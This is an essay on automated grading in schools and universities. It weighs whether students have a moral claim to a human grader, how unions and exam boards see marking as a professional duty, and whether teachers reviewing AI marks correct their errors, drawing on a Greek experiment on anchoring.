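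If software took over both A level and university marking and made no more mistakes than people had, university students may have more to lose than A level students. They can often ask the lecturer about a mark now, whereas A level students would deal with the exam board as before. But a lecturer who explains a mark poorly is fully accountable only if somebody else in the university can do something about it.

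## Does a student have a moral claim to be graded by a person?

The candidate whose history essay got 17 instead of 24 had an obvious grievance. Suppose instead that 17 was the right mark. The board's automated grader is as accurate and fair as a good examiner, and the candidate failed because the essay was weak. Did the board still wrong the candidate by not having a person read it?

Many students would prefer a human examiner, but a moral claim is stronger than a preference. If students have such a claim, an institution wrongs them by leaving their grades to a machine, even if the machine is cheaper and most students are happy with it.

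People play some part in every automated mark, since they write the mark scheme and choose or build the software. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, an American law article about state decisions, Huq (2020) argues that a right to some human involvement would therefore be meaningless. To mean something, the right must require a person to exercise judgement after the machine has classified the individual. In grading, a person would have to judge the student's own work after it was handed in.

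### Reasons a student can use

In 2009 Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools, and it introduced a statistical model to identify weak teachers. Some lost their jobs partly because of its results, and could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, uses the case to argue that powerful institutions owe people explanations. Someone might extend the argument to grading like this:

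1. Exam boards and universities have power over students' prospects that students cannot reasonably avoid.
2. Students need to be able to protect their interests against that power.
3. They can do so only if someone gives them reasons for their grades.
4. Only a human grader can give those reasons.
5. Therefore, institutions owe students a human grader.

Vredenburgh defends versions of the first three premises. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if people would lose too much by staying out of it. This covers A levels and degrees, even though nobody forces students to take them, but not practice quizzes.

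Students need to protect their interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them and getting mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these because the authorities arrest and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Students do all three when they comment on a proposed rubric, find out what a good essay needs and challenge a mark.

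A score without reasons may be too little for a person to act on. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what to do with the score. A student who receives only a mark of 17 is in much the same position.

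The reasons given for a grade don't have to describe what the marker was thinking. Vredenburgh distinguishes the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that justify the decision, and thinks the justification is usually enough. In Australia, a government program wrongly accused many people of owing money because it assumed they had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could correct the mistake without knowing how the program had handled their own file. Similarly, a student needs the relevant part of the mark scheme and an explanation of where the essay fell short of it.

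In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Grading partly supports their objection. A student with full marks has nothing to dispute, and one who can have an expert re-mark the work may not care about the first marker's reasons. But students must first decide whether to ask for a re-mark, and Vredenburgh notes that an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

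The argument fails at the claim that only a human grader can give reasons. Vredenburgh does not make that claim, and says that human bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms. For some decisions, Vredenburgh would even let AI systems explain the outcome and save human experts for people who are appealing. The person who explains a mark also needn't be the one who gave it.

### Each essay on its own merits

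A common complaint about the 2020 formula was that nobody had judged each student on their own merits. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this ideal individual justice and argues that only human judgement can serve it. For grading, the argument would run:

1. Institutions owe each student a judgement on the merits of their own work.
2. Judging work on its merits means assessing it without comparing it with earlier work or generalising from it.
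3. Automated graders can only generalise from earlier work.
4. People can judge without doing so.
5. Therefore, institutions owe each student a human judgement.

It is hard to deny that students deserve a judgement of their own work. This is a stronger objection to grade-setting formulas than to automated graders, which do process that work. Huq borrows an example from philosophy that helps show the difference. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now, but a friend who walks past can see that it is. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing.

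The 2020 formula was like the absent owner. A grader that takes the essay as input is more like the friend, although less so if it just rewards length. Huq adds that penalties based only on statistics do not deter people, because the penalties don't depend on what each person did. Likewise, students who would get the same grade whatever they wrote have little reason to write well.

Taken literally, the ban on comparison would also rule out most human marking, because examiners learn the standard from sample answers. Binns recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination.

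A more modest version would require only that a marker can recognise when an essay is unusual and still judge it well. Suppose a question asks about the speaker of a poem, and one student answers with a letter from the speaker to the poet. An examiner can work out whether the letter shows the understanding that the mark scheme rewards, and can ask a senior colleague if the scheme doesn't cover the case. A simple feature-based engine could do neither. A good language model might recognise the understanding, and a machine as accurate and fair as a good examiner would do so about as often. The modest version therefore depends on how good the machines are.

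Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, give a reason to doubt that automated graders are good enough. They argue that, in societies with structural injustice, algorithms left to themselves use too crude a model of which cases are relevantly alike. An automated grader might give the same low mark to two essays in short, plain sentences, though one student understands the theory but is still learning English and the other has little to say. That would be a serious fault, but a machine as fair as a good examiner would not have it.

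Binns also warns that institutions can create an injustice by applying human judgement unevenly. If a board sent only unusual essays to examiners, it would probably use software to identify them, and a student whose unusual essay the software missed would not get the human judgement that others received.

### A judge who could be in the student's place

A juror who convicts someone this year could be a defendant next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think this matters morally, because people who could change places judge with the thought "there but for the grace of God". The legal system will be ready for robot jurors, they suggest half-seriously, when it has robot defendants. A version for grading would be:

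1. Nobody should have the power to judge others without being open to the same kind of judgement.
2. Examiners are open to it and machines are not.
3. Therefore, machines should not grade students.

Their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), describes this as a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines became better in every practical respect. If this reason applies to grading, the candidate who rightly got 17 has a complaint after all.

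The argument suits juries better than exams. Jurors live under the laws they apply, so a verdict can be a form of self-rule, but an exam is not. Examiners have sat exams themselves, but few will sit an A level again, so another candidate is more able to change places with the person being graded. Even so, most candidates would rather have an expert examiner.

Perhaps role-reversibility only requires examiners to remember being graded themselves. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that it makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. But an examiner who adds two marks out of pity is unfair to the other candidates and misleads the universities that rely on the grade. Huq objects more generally that mercy is a favour nobody is entitled to, so it can't be the basis of a right.

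Mercy belongs more in decisions about a person than in decisions about a piece of work. For example, a university might have to decide whether a student who narrowly failed a module after a bereavement can continue with the degree. People could still make that decision even if machines did all the marking.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in another way. In grading, one such end is to get people with power over students to use it carefully. An exam board could encourage this by making its senior staff answer for the automated grader's mistakes.

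### Work written for a reader

An engineering teacher, Swanson (2026), in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, describes a student who redid an assignment because of an encouraging comment and came to say how much it had helped. Swanson had neither written the comment nor seen it. The tool had sent it automatically, along with a grade. The comment was accurate, but Swanson felt that something was wrong and removed the automatic feature in April 2026. One explanation of what was wrong is this:

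1. Students address some of their work to a reader, whom they hope to inform, persuade or move.
2. A teacher who asks for such work owes the student a reader's attention.
3. Software can produce accurate comments but can't give that attention.
4. Therefore, a person must read the work.
5. Therefore, a person must grade it.

A short story or a dissertation is plainly addressed to a reader, while a page of algebra usually isn't. Exam essays are harder to classify, because an A level candidate writes for strangers and expects a mark but no reply. The argument is therefore strongest in classrooms and universities, where students know who asked for the work.

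Part of the problem in Swanson's classroom was that the student was mistaken about who had written the comment. Swanson now advises schools to tell students plainly when AI drafts comments and grades. Disclosure would have prevented the mistake, but the student still would not have had a human reader. The student in the Cambridge-led focus groups who worried that nobody important would read an essay already knew that a machine might mark it.

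A more skilful machine wouldn't obviously help either. If you show a friend a story, you want to know what your friend thinks of it, and a cleverer comment from someone else is no substitute. Even if a future machine counted as a reader, its opinion would also have to matter to the student.

A student's claim to have a person read their work is weak support for a claim to have a person grade it. A teacher could read the story, tell the student what worked and leave the mark to software. Swanson wants more than this, and now checks every grade against the student's work before returning it, because software can propose a judgement but "cannot own one". But that reason is about accountability, and Swanson still lets the AI draft every grade.

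Teachers benefit from reading students' work as well. *What Students Gain When Teachers — Not AI — Grade Students' Work* (Allgood and Aniefuna, 2026) describes how Allgood planned a year of middle-school lessons from a close analysis of students' tests. This is a good reason for teachers to look at the work themselves, but it doesn't show that each student has a claim to be graded by a person.

### The best marker, human or not

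If a machine makes fewer mistakes than an examiner, a student who insists on the examiner is less likely to get the right grade. Huq considers accuracy, participation, reasons, individual treatment and effects on society as grounds for a right to a human decision, and finds that none of them supports a general right. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as proposing a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion about the right in European law, and proposes protecting people's agency by other means.

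Huq's evidence comes mainly from criminal justice. When probation officers overrode a statistical prediction of reoffending, they tended to make it less accurate. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. These findings show that adding a person to a decision can add errors and bias, but they don't show that examiners would make a good machine's marks worse, since predicting a crime is very different from marking an essay.

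Insisting on human graders can also preserve existing faults. In Huq's view, correcting decisions one at a time may delay repairs to the system that would help everyone. Requiring a person to grade can also delay feedback. Swanson once came back from two days of school trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. Without an AI tool, the practical choice would have been to mark each one "credit" or "no credit", leaving any misunderstandings uncorrected.

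The reasons a human examiner gives may be less valuable than they look. Huq considers human decisions roughly as opaque as those of machine-learning systems. An examiner who has to explain an old mark may reread the essay and come up with a justification that has little to do with why they gave the mark. A sound justification would still meet Vredenburgh's standard, but so would a sound one from a machine.

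A person's signature on a decision does not guarantee that a person composed the reasons for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, including the analysis, for a human referee to check and sign. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

Human judgement does not always protect a student's dignity either. Huq points out that a human decision-maker may be hurried or dislike you, and that having a powerful stranger assess your flaws can be humiliating. Swanson found that students would readily say the AI had made a mistake, but would not say the same to their teacher's face. A shy student may find a machine's draft mark easier to dispute than a mark from a person.

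Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also think automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted. But they concede that people often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output, so their argument better supports having people decide from the start than having them check afterwards.

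Huq also accepts that machine decisions are unsuitable where the decision has an ethical or other normative element, or where nobody has a sound measure of what the machine is supposed to predict. Both limits matter for essays, because whether an argument is persuasive is a question of value, and the only measure of it is what good judges think. By Huq's reasoning, the case for machines is therefore stronger for arithmetic than for essays. But Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that predict outcomes from past data, and a language model that reads an essay as well as an examiner would weaken this objection to grading essays by machine.

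People can also keep standards open to change, since an examiner who meets an excellent answer that nobody anticipated can ask for a change to the mark scheme. Huq argues that reasons of this kind justify a human role somewhere in the system but don't give each individual a right to one. An exam board would need examiners to read a good sample of scripts every year, but not necessarily every student's script.

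Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid relying on flawed data and meet the industry's usual standards. Huq adds that a single error doesn't by itself show that anyone has been wronged, just as a society with criminal trials accepts that some convictions will be mistaken. This is hard to accept for the candidate who got 17 instead of 24 when an examiner could easily have corrected the mark. Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that individuals need a right to contest AI decisions as well as rules for the system as a whole.

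Huq also worries that the people who appeal may be the wealthier or better informed, rather than those with the strongest cases. Some will win without deserving to, and where places are limited, someone else may lose a place as a result.

### Four graders

Few people object to multiple-choice scanners, although nobody reads the answer sheets. A student with the answer key can check the result. A general claim to a human grader would rule out the scanner, so defenders of role-reversible judgement must limit their principle to marking that calls for judgement. The key itself may still be wrong, and a student who thinks so needs someone with the authority to change it.

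If an examiner reads every word, gives the right mark and refuses to comment on it, the student still has a good complaint, even though a person graded the work. The mark alone doesn't help them improve or decide whether to appeal. They also gain little from having a human reader, because without a response they can hardly tell that anyone read their work. A level examiners come close to this, but the published mark scheme and the board's reviews partly make up for the lack of comments.

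A flawless grader that can't explain its marks is a harder case. Suppose it always gives the mark that the best examiners would agree on after unlimited discussion. An appeal would be pointless, because there would be no errors to correct. Students would still want to know how to do better, and they would have to trust that the grader was flawless. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque procedure for high-stakes entitlements if people couldn't learn how to meet its rules. An A level grade looks like an entitlement, since there is no quota and everyone who reaches the standard should get it. But a teacher could go through the essay with the student and explain the mark, so even in this case students have a claim to an explanation, but not to be graded by a person.

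The case for automation is strongest when a machine explains its marks well and makes fewer errors than people. Its explanation may not describe how it arrived at the mark, but a student can check the justification against the essay. The main danger is that a persuasive explanation of a wrong mark could discourage a student from making a justified appeal. Vredenburgh recognises a similar danger in simplified explanations, which can give people an illusion of understanding.

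Letting a student refuse this machine and ask for a human examiner seems harmless for a class essay. In a competitive exam, it would give some candidates a less accurate marker than others, and a candidate whose examiner was too generous might take a place from someone who had accepted the machine. A university could respect such preferences more fairly by having a person read and discuss the work after the machine had marked it.

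### Which claims would survive better machines?

Students have no general moral claim to a human grader, though for some work they have a good claim to a human reader. They also have a strong claim to reasons for a high-stakes grade and a way to dispute it.

| Argument | What it supports in grading | Would better machines weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usable reasons | Reasons for the grade and an appeal | No, though machines could supply more of the reasons |
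| Own merits | A human decision on work that machines judge badly | Yes |
| Role-reversibility | A human decision, mainly where mercy is appropriate | No |
| A reader's recognition | A human reader for some work, but not necessarily a human mark | Probably not |

Binns's strict version of individual justice would support a human decision however good the machines became, but few examiners could meet its standard.

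An appeal still needs a person, even when the machine marks more accurately. If an examiner marked the essay again from scratch, the new mark would be more likely to be wrong than the old one. The examiner should instead check whether the student's objection is right and how it affects the mark. The machine's overall accuracy can't settle that, and if the objection is right, someone at the exam board has to be able to change the grade.

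## Is grading part of a teacher's professional duty?

Teachers could have a duty to grade even if no student has a right to a human grader. They might owe it to the public, who rely on grades, or to their profession. The University of Pennsylvania's *Faculty Authority to Assign Grades and Academic Integrity* (1996) calls grading an "obligation and right" of faculty members. If it were only a right, a lecturer could let software do the grading, but an obligation may rule that out.

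### How professional is marking?

Medicine and law count as professions largely because their members have expert knowledge, owe a duty to the person they serve, use their own judgement when the rules don't settle a case, and answer to fellow members for those judgements. People who mark students' work meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Classroom teacher | University examiner | Seasonal exam marker |
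|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Knows the subject and the pupils | Often a specialist in the topic | Usually a current or former teacher |
| Duty to the person served | Direct | Direct | Only through the exam board |
| Discretion | Wide in class, narrower for coursework | Wide, within a rubric | Narrow |
| Scrutiny by peers | Little, except for coursework | Second markers and external examiners | Constant |

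The seasonal marker has the least freedom but the most supervision. English exam boards slip pre-marked answers into a marker's work to check their accuracy, and few doctors face a similar test. None of the three is likely to lose the right to practise over a few bad marks, whereas a doctor might over a few bad diagnoses, but a board can stop a marker's work.

University lecturers make the strongest claims to authority over grades. In *Contours of Academic Freedom*, the American Association of University Professors considers a dean who threatens to change a student's grade, and argues that only other academics should review the grade or authorise a change. It reasons that a profession sets its own standards of judgement, and that only people with teaching experience can tell whether a colleague has graded unfairly. The Canadian Association of University Teachers goes further. Its *Academic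 Freedom in the Assignment of Student Grades* (2015) gives the lecturer "sole authority" over grades, subject to official appeals. Some American courts have nevertheless let administrators change grades.

Both associations were worried about interfering administrators, not software. Their principle could protect a lecturer who wants to use an automated grader, because CAUT objects to any policy that stops lecturers from giving grades they can defend as reasonable. A lecturer who had tested the software carefully might well be able to defend its marks.

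The duty to the person served is more awkward in grading than in medicine. A patient and a doctor usually want the same thing, but a student wants a high grade, while employers and other students need an accurate one. Teachers who know the student feel this conflict, which may help explain why the grades they predicted in 2020 were so generous. England deals with it by sending A level papers to examiners who don't know the students. A teacher's closeness to students is therefore a good reason for the teacher to read their work, but also a reason for someone else to decide the grade.

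### Vouching for a student

The argument that grading is a professional duty begins with the public's reliance on grades. A hospital patient cannot test whether a new nurse understands drug doses, and has to trust people who could. An AAUP statement on university government assigns this judgment to the faculty, who set the requirements for a degree and determine when students have met them.

But that duty belongs to the faculty as a whole. British departments already meet it without having every academic read every script, since second markers and external examiners usually see only a sample. The argument supports keeping academics in charge of the standard and familiar enough with students' work to know whether it meets that standard, but it doesn't establish that an academic has to mark each essay.

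Teachers also learn from marking what to teach next. A 2026 conference paper from New Zealand's secondary teachers' union, the Post Primary Teachers' Association (PPTA), calls marking "how the profession learns", according to the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*. The paper adds that marking is how many teachers know their students. Copeland (2026) argues in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that feedback is one of the main ways students get a lecturer's expertise applied to their own work. These points are persuasive when the teacher will keep teaching the student. They are weaker for an A level examiner, who never meets the student, though the examiner's own pupils may benefit from what the examiner learns.

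Finally, professionals stake their reputations on their judgements, which gives them a reason to take care. This is the weakest part of the argument. It works only if people can trace a bad mark to whoever gave it, which is much easier in a seminar of fifteen than in a national exam. It also doesn't require professionals to do all the work themselves. Engineers sign calculations done by software, provided they know enough about the software to be willing to do so.

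### What unions and testing bodies want

The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, approved a policy on AI in July 2024 (Schultz, 2024, *NEA Approves AI Guidance, But It's Vital for Educators to Tread Carefully*). Under the policy, set out in NEA's *VII. Full Statement Text*, AI analysis alone should never decide high-stakes matters such as student assessment or graduation, which must rest "primarily" on human expertise. This wording leaves room for software to do much of the marking.

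*Principles for use of artificial intelligence*, issued by Britain's University and College Union (UCU) in March 2026, opposes automating grading "in a way that diminishes the professional role of educators". A lecturer or manager could not easily tell from this whether a particular system diminishes that role. The British Council's *Checklist for teachers* (2026) is more practical, telling teachers never to let AI marks alone determine a learner's grade and to disclose any AI-assisted grading in official records.

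The PPTA paper urged the union to reject full automation of high-stakes marking and support a hybrid in which teachers keep control. It reported that some members were "all for" AI marking because it would save time, as long as a teacher remained responsible. NAHT, a British union for school leaders, wants final responsibility to rest with "accountable people" and has backed trials of AI marking.

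The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) asks for more control than most. It recommends that lecturers be able to opt out of assessments that use AI, and that elected committees of staff and students have a way to get harmful contracts cancelled. In its survey, 71% of respondents said administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI. Only about 500 of the 5,000 members invited took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The complaint still matters for grading, because lecturers cannot take professional responsibility for software they had no say in choosing.

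None of these organisations wants to keep software out of marking altogether. Among testing bodies, the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) is more enthusiastic. It already uses automated scoring in a national writing test. Its *Embracing AI in student assessments* describes plans to try AI on past exam answers in a range of subjects, and to use it more widely only where it proves good enough. The London School of Economics has also allowed AI-assisted marking, under principles it put into effect for a pilot year in 2025/26, according to its *School position on generative AI*.

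In November 2023 the head of AQA, an English exam board, said that AI could check human markers "pretty much tomorrow morning" and that only public confidence stood in the way, Schools Week reported. Ofqual (2026) sees promise in using AI to check quality and train markers, but in January it judged the technology "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Its head, Sir Ian Bauckham, later said that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system, but that "we must remain in charge" (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

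Ofqual's January verdict could change if the software improves. The regulator has also argued, in the education magazine Tes, that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams using expert judgement. That expectation deserves respect while it lasts, but it comes from how the exams work now, and people who book the Duolingo test don't share it.

### Would people forget how to mark?

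Someone who checks a machine's marks or sets a grade boundary has to know what a good answer looks like, and people learn that largely by marking. If an exam board automated its marking tomorrow, its senior examiners could still set sound boundaries next summer. But perhaps fifteen years later they would have retired, and their successors would find it harder without the same experience of marking.

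New Zealand may be an early example. According to the PPTA paper, the number of people checking marks in the national reading, writing and maths tests fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. The drop means that fewer people are getting practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at marking. The union's other evidence is teachers' testimony that marking external exams deepens their understanding of standards. Wheeler (2025), in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement*, warns that automation may deskill academics, but provides no measurements to support the argument. The Air France pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring an autopilot, are a worrying precedent, though their job was very different.

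Exam boards could use their seeded answers to test the claim fairly cheaply, by comparing whether examiners who have spent a few years only checking software's marks do worse than colleagues who have kept marking.

A board can also automate much of its marking and still give people practice. NZQA reports that people marked 20,128 responses in New Zealand's May 2025 writing test, equal to more than 36% of the number of students who took part, and did so without seeing the software's score. But NZQA chose responses that were close to the pass mark or that the software was unsure about, such as very short or repetitive ones. Markers who see only these will become expert at judging work near the pass mark but may rarely read an excellent essay. This matters little in a pass-or-fail test, but it would be poor preparation for deciding what deserves an A.

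The risk of losing expertise is therefore a good reason to keep a group of practising markers and give them some scripts chosen at random from the whole range, but not a reason for people to mark everything. Software might even help to train markers, as Ofqual suggests.

### Marking or teaching?

Copeland imagines a lecturer who sets a 1,500-word essay for 50 students and writes 200 words of feedback on each. The lecturer reads and writes 85,000 words in total, slightly less than the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. At ten minutes an essay, the marking takes more than eight hours, and most lecturers set more than one assignment.

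The hours teachers spend grading come out of preparing lessons, talking to students or sleeping. An English teacher in the pilot that Tian and colleagues ran usually took two or three weeks to grade students' writing, and by then a class may have moved on. Teachers have a duty to teach as well as to grade, so if the profession insists that they do all the grading themselves, it should say what they ought to give up to make time for it.

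AI marking doesn't always save teachers time. When Wensleydale School in Yorkshire tried it on mock exams, staff had more work because they kept marking the papers themselves, according to Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*. The software also cost about 45p for each long answer, or £67.50 for a class of 30 writing five answers each. The extra work might disappear once staff trusted the system, but managers could then use the time saved to enlarge classes, leaving teachers as busy as before. In TUC's *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, ten British education unions accept that AI can complement teaching but say it cannot solve deeper problems such as underfunding.

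Professions also delegate routine work without ceasing to be professions. A laboratory counts a patient's blood cells, and the doctor decides what the count means for that patient. Much marking is similarly routine, including vocabulary tests and most algebra. A teacher who uses software to mark a weekly quiz gets one of many measures of a pupil's progress, and can check a surprising result by asking the pupil a question the next morning.

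A blood count is evidence for a diagnosis, but the mark on an exam essay may be a large part of the final result, so delegating it is closer to delegating the diagnosis itself. Doctors who delegate to junior colleagues also train their successors. Chief examiners do something similar when they delegate to thousands of human markers, but those who delegate to software need another way to find their successors.

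### What the profession should keep

An article on AI from Loughborough University argues that the right person must have authority at the right point, and that involving a human somewhere isn't enough. Under its proposal, academics would approve the task and the rubric, and could not outsource the final academic judgement.

The case for keeping control of the criteria is the clearest. Whoever decides that a history essay should earn marks for its argument and not its spelling is deciding what a history qualification means. More accurate software can't settle this, because nobody can measure its accuracy until people have decided what should earn marks.

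Hard cases should also go to people, at least while software marks them less well than people do. But software can miss some of these cases, and NZQA selects them partly by the software's confidence in its score. Professionals therefore need to control how the testing body chooses the cases, and to read some unflagged ones too.

Whether a professional should make the final decision depends on the kind of grade. A teacher deciding an end-of-year grade weighs several pieces of work and may know that the student wrote one of them during a bad week. This takes judgement, so the teacher should make the decision even if software marked every piece. At A level, the final step is arithmetic, so professionals should instead keep the decision about where to set grade boundaries.

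### Principle and pay

Unions rarely separate professional standards from members' jobs. The European teachers' federation, ETUCE (2026), launched a handbook on 26 November and asked how unions can stop AI from undermining education workers' "rights, professional autonomy and working conditions". In its principles, UCU opposes both automated grading that diminishes educators and AI that erodes job security.

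UCU has a further interest in marking, because its members can refuse to do it during a dispute. The union has issued guidance for such a boycott, which would put less pressure on an employer with a working automated grader. That interest doesn't make UCU's argument wrong, and the other side has interests too. Universities want to save money and software companies want customers. Even the American Federation of Teachers, which now wants to restrict students' use of AI, set up a $23 million training academy with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026).

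Teachers' interests also conflict. When software does the marking, a salaried teacher may earn the same and get some evenings back, while a seasonal marker loses the fee. Self-interest alone would therefore lead many classroom teachers to welcome automation, as some PPTA members do. Those who resist it may be acting on principle, or may expect larger classes to follow.

It is fairer to ask whether a demand would still make sense if everyone's job and pay were safe than to guess at motives. Academic control of the rubric would still make sense, and so would keeping enough practising markers to check the software. The AAUP's rule that technology must never justify lower wages would not. It may be reasonable to bargain for, but it has no bearing on who grades best.

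Having enough time to do the work properly belongs in both categories. A contract that gave checkers more time for each essay would improve their working conditions and might also have saved the history candidate's college place.

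## Does human review make a machine's mark accountable?

More time to check the essay would have helped the history candidate only if the teacher had used it to form an independent opinion, which was harder with the machine's mark of 17 already on the screen.

Most proposals for automated marking include someone in that teacher's position, who checks the machine's mark and signs it off. In Tian and colleagues' pilot, an engineering teacher compared the software to a new teaching assistant, adding that "I still review and make final grading decisions". *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) also has the model propose scores while the instructor remains responsible for the grade. Students seem to favour human review too. The undergraduates surveyed for *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* opposed AI for high-stakes grading by 78 to 14, and by 69 to 24 they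 wanted a person to review any scores AI did give.

The signature means little unless the reviewer has enough time to read the work and judges it independently, instead of looking for reasons to accept the machine's mark. The reviewer also needs the power to change the mark and the willingness to use it. An institution can grant the power in one line of a policy, and under some laws it matters whether the reviewer has that power in practice. Willingness is harder to arrange. If an exam board pays by the script, for instance, a reviewer who takes time to question the machine's marks earns less per hour than one who accepts them all.

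### Would a teacher overrule the machine?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested independence and willingness with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, beside a list showing which of the five answers were right. About half the teachers saw work with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. The rest saw work with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was generous.

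The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and the rest that it came from an AI grader. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark, which differed from the 5 by 3 marks.

| | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
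| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 |
| Generous mark (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 |

The main finding is that, after a harsh mark, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label than under the colleague's label. The two averages in the table differ by only 0.20 marks, or about 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that compares teachers of the same subject in the same county and adjusts for characteristics such as age, experience and usual leniency. It estimates the effect of the label at 0.30 marks, which is 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. Adjusting is legitimate even in a randomised experiment, because chance can put stricter teachers in one group. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 marks, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

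For generous marks the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks can't be ruled out. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered the experiment in advance, but their public entry describes only one comparison between the two labels, not separate analyses of harsh and generous marks. Splitting the results gives researchers more chances to find something striking, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 22%.

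The label may matter less than both groups' failure to correct the marks fully. Even with a list of right and wrong answers in front of them, teachers removed on average only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the generous one. This looks like anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen influences their judgement, and Goulas and colleagues interpret it that way. But no group marked the same work without seeing a 5, so we can't tell how much of the gap the 5 caused. Some teachers may simply have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserve exactly 8. Review did move the average mark towards the fair one, but a student whose mark was three too low could get half of that back and still miss the grade.

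After the teachers had given their marks, the researchers asked them to rate the ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and comprehension of whoever had given the 5. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through these perceptions. For harsh marks, they estimated that about 73% of the effect passed through perceived ability and about 47% through perceived responsibility. The two shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. The researchers suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of a competent machine.

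It is hard to see how teachers could have deferred to the AI because they thought it more able. The same paper reports that they rated it below a colleague on ability even when the mark was harsh, though by a smaller margin than when it was generous. The ratings also came after the marking, so a teacher who had let the 5 stand may have rated its source kindly to justify the decision. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

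In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said of the teachers, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". An exam board therefore can't use reviewers' stated trust in the software to predict whether they will correct it. It also shouldn't assume that enthusiasts will do better. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. It was also clear among humanities teachers, who would check essays, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

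The survey's conditions differed from those of real exam marking. Half the teachers finished in 7.2 minutes or less, the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, and no real student's grade depended on the answer. Real reviewers have more reason to take care, but they also have hundreds of scripts and no list of which parts are right. Goulas and colleagues think such pressures could lead people either to rely more on the machine or to judge for themselves. Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it can't show how often reviewers would change a correct mark to a wrong one.

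### What 1,000 essays would cost

Institutions mostly want automated marking because it saves examiners' time, but careful review uses up the time saved. Suppose a board has 1,000 history essays, an examiner needs ten minutes to mark each one properly, and the machine puts 40 of them on the wrong side of the pass mark. Marking them all without the machine would take about 167 hours.

The table uses invented figures to compare five ways of combining human and machine marking. In parallel marking, an examiner and the machine mark every essay separately, and a second examiner reads the 100 essays on which they differ most. In the last row, the machine flags 200 essays as doubtful, including 24 of the 40 with wrong results. Examiners read those 200 and another 40 chosen at random from the remaining 800.

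| Design | Examiners' hours | Wrong results an examiner reads | Does the examiner see the machine's mark first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check of every essay | 167 | 40 | Yes |
| Quick check of every essay (90 seconds) | 25 | 40 | Yes |
| Parallel marking | 183 | 40 | No |
| Random sample of 50 | 8 | about 2 | No |
| Doubtful essays, plus a few others | 40 | about 25 | No |

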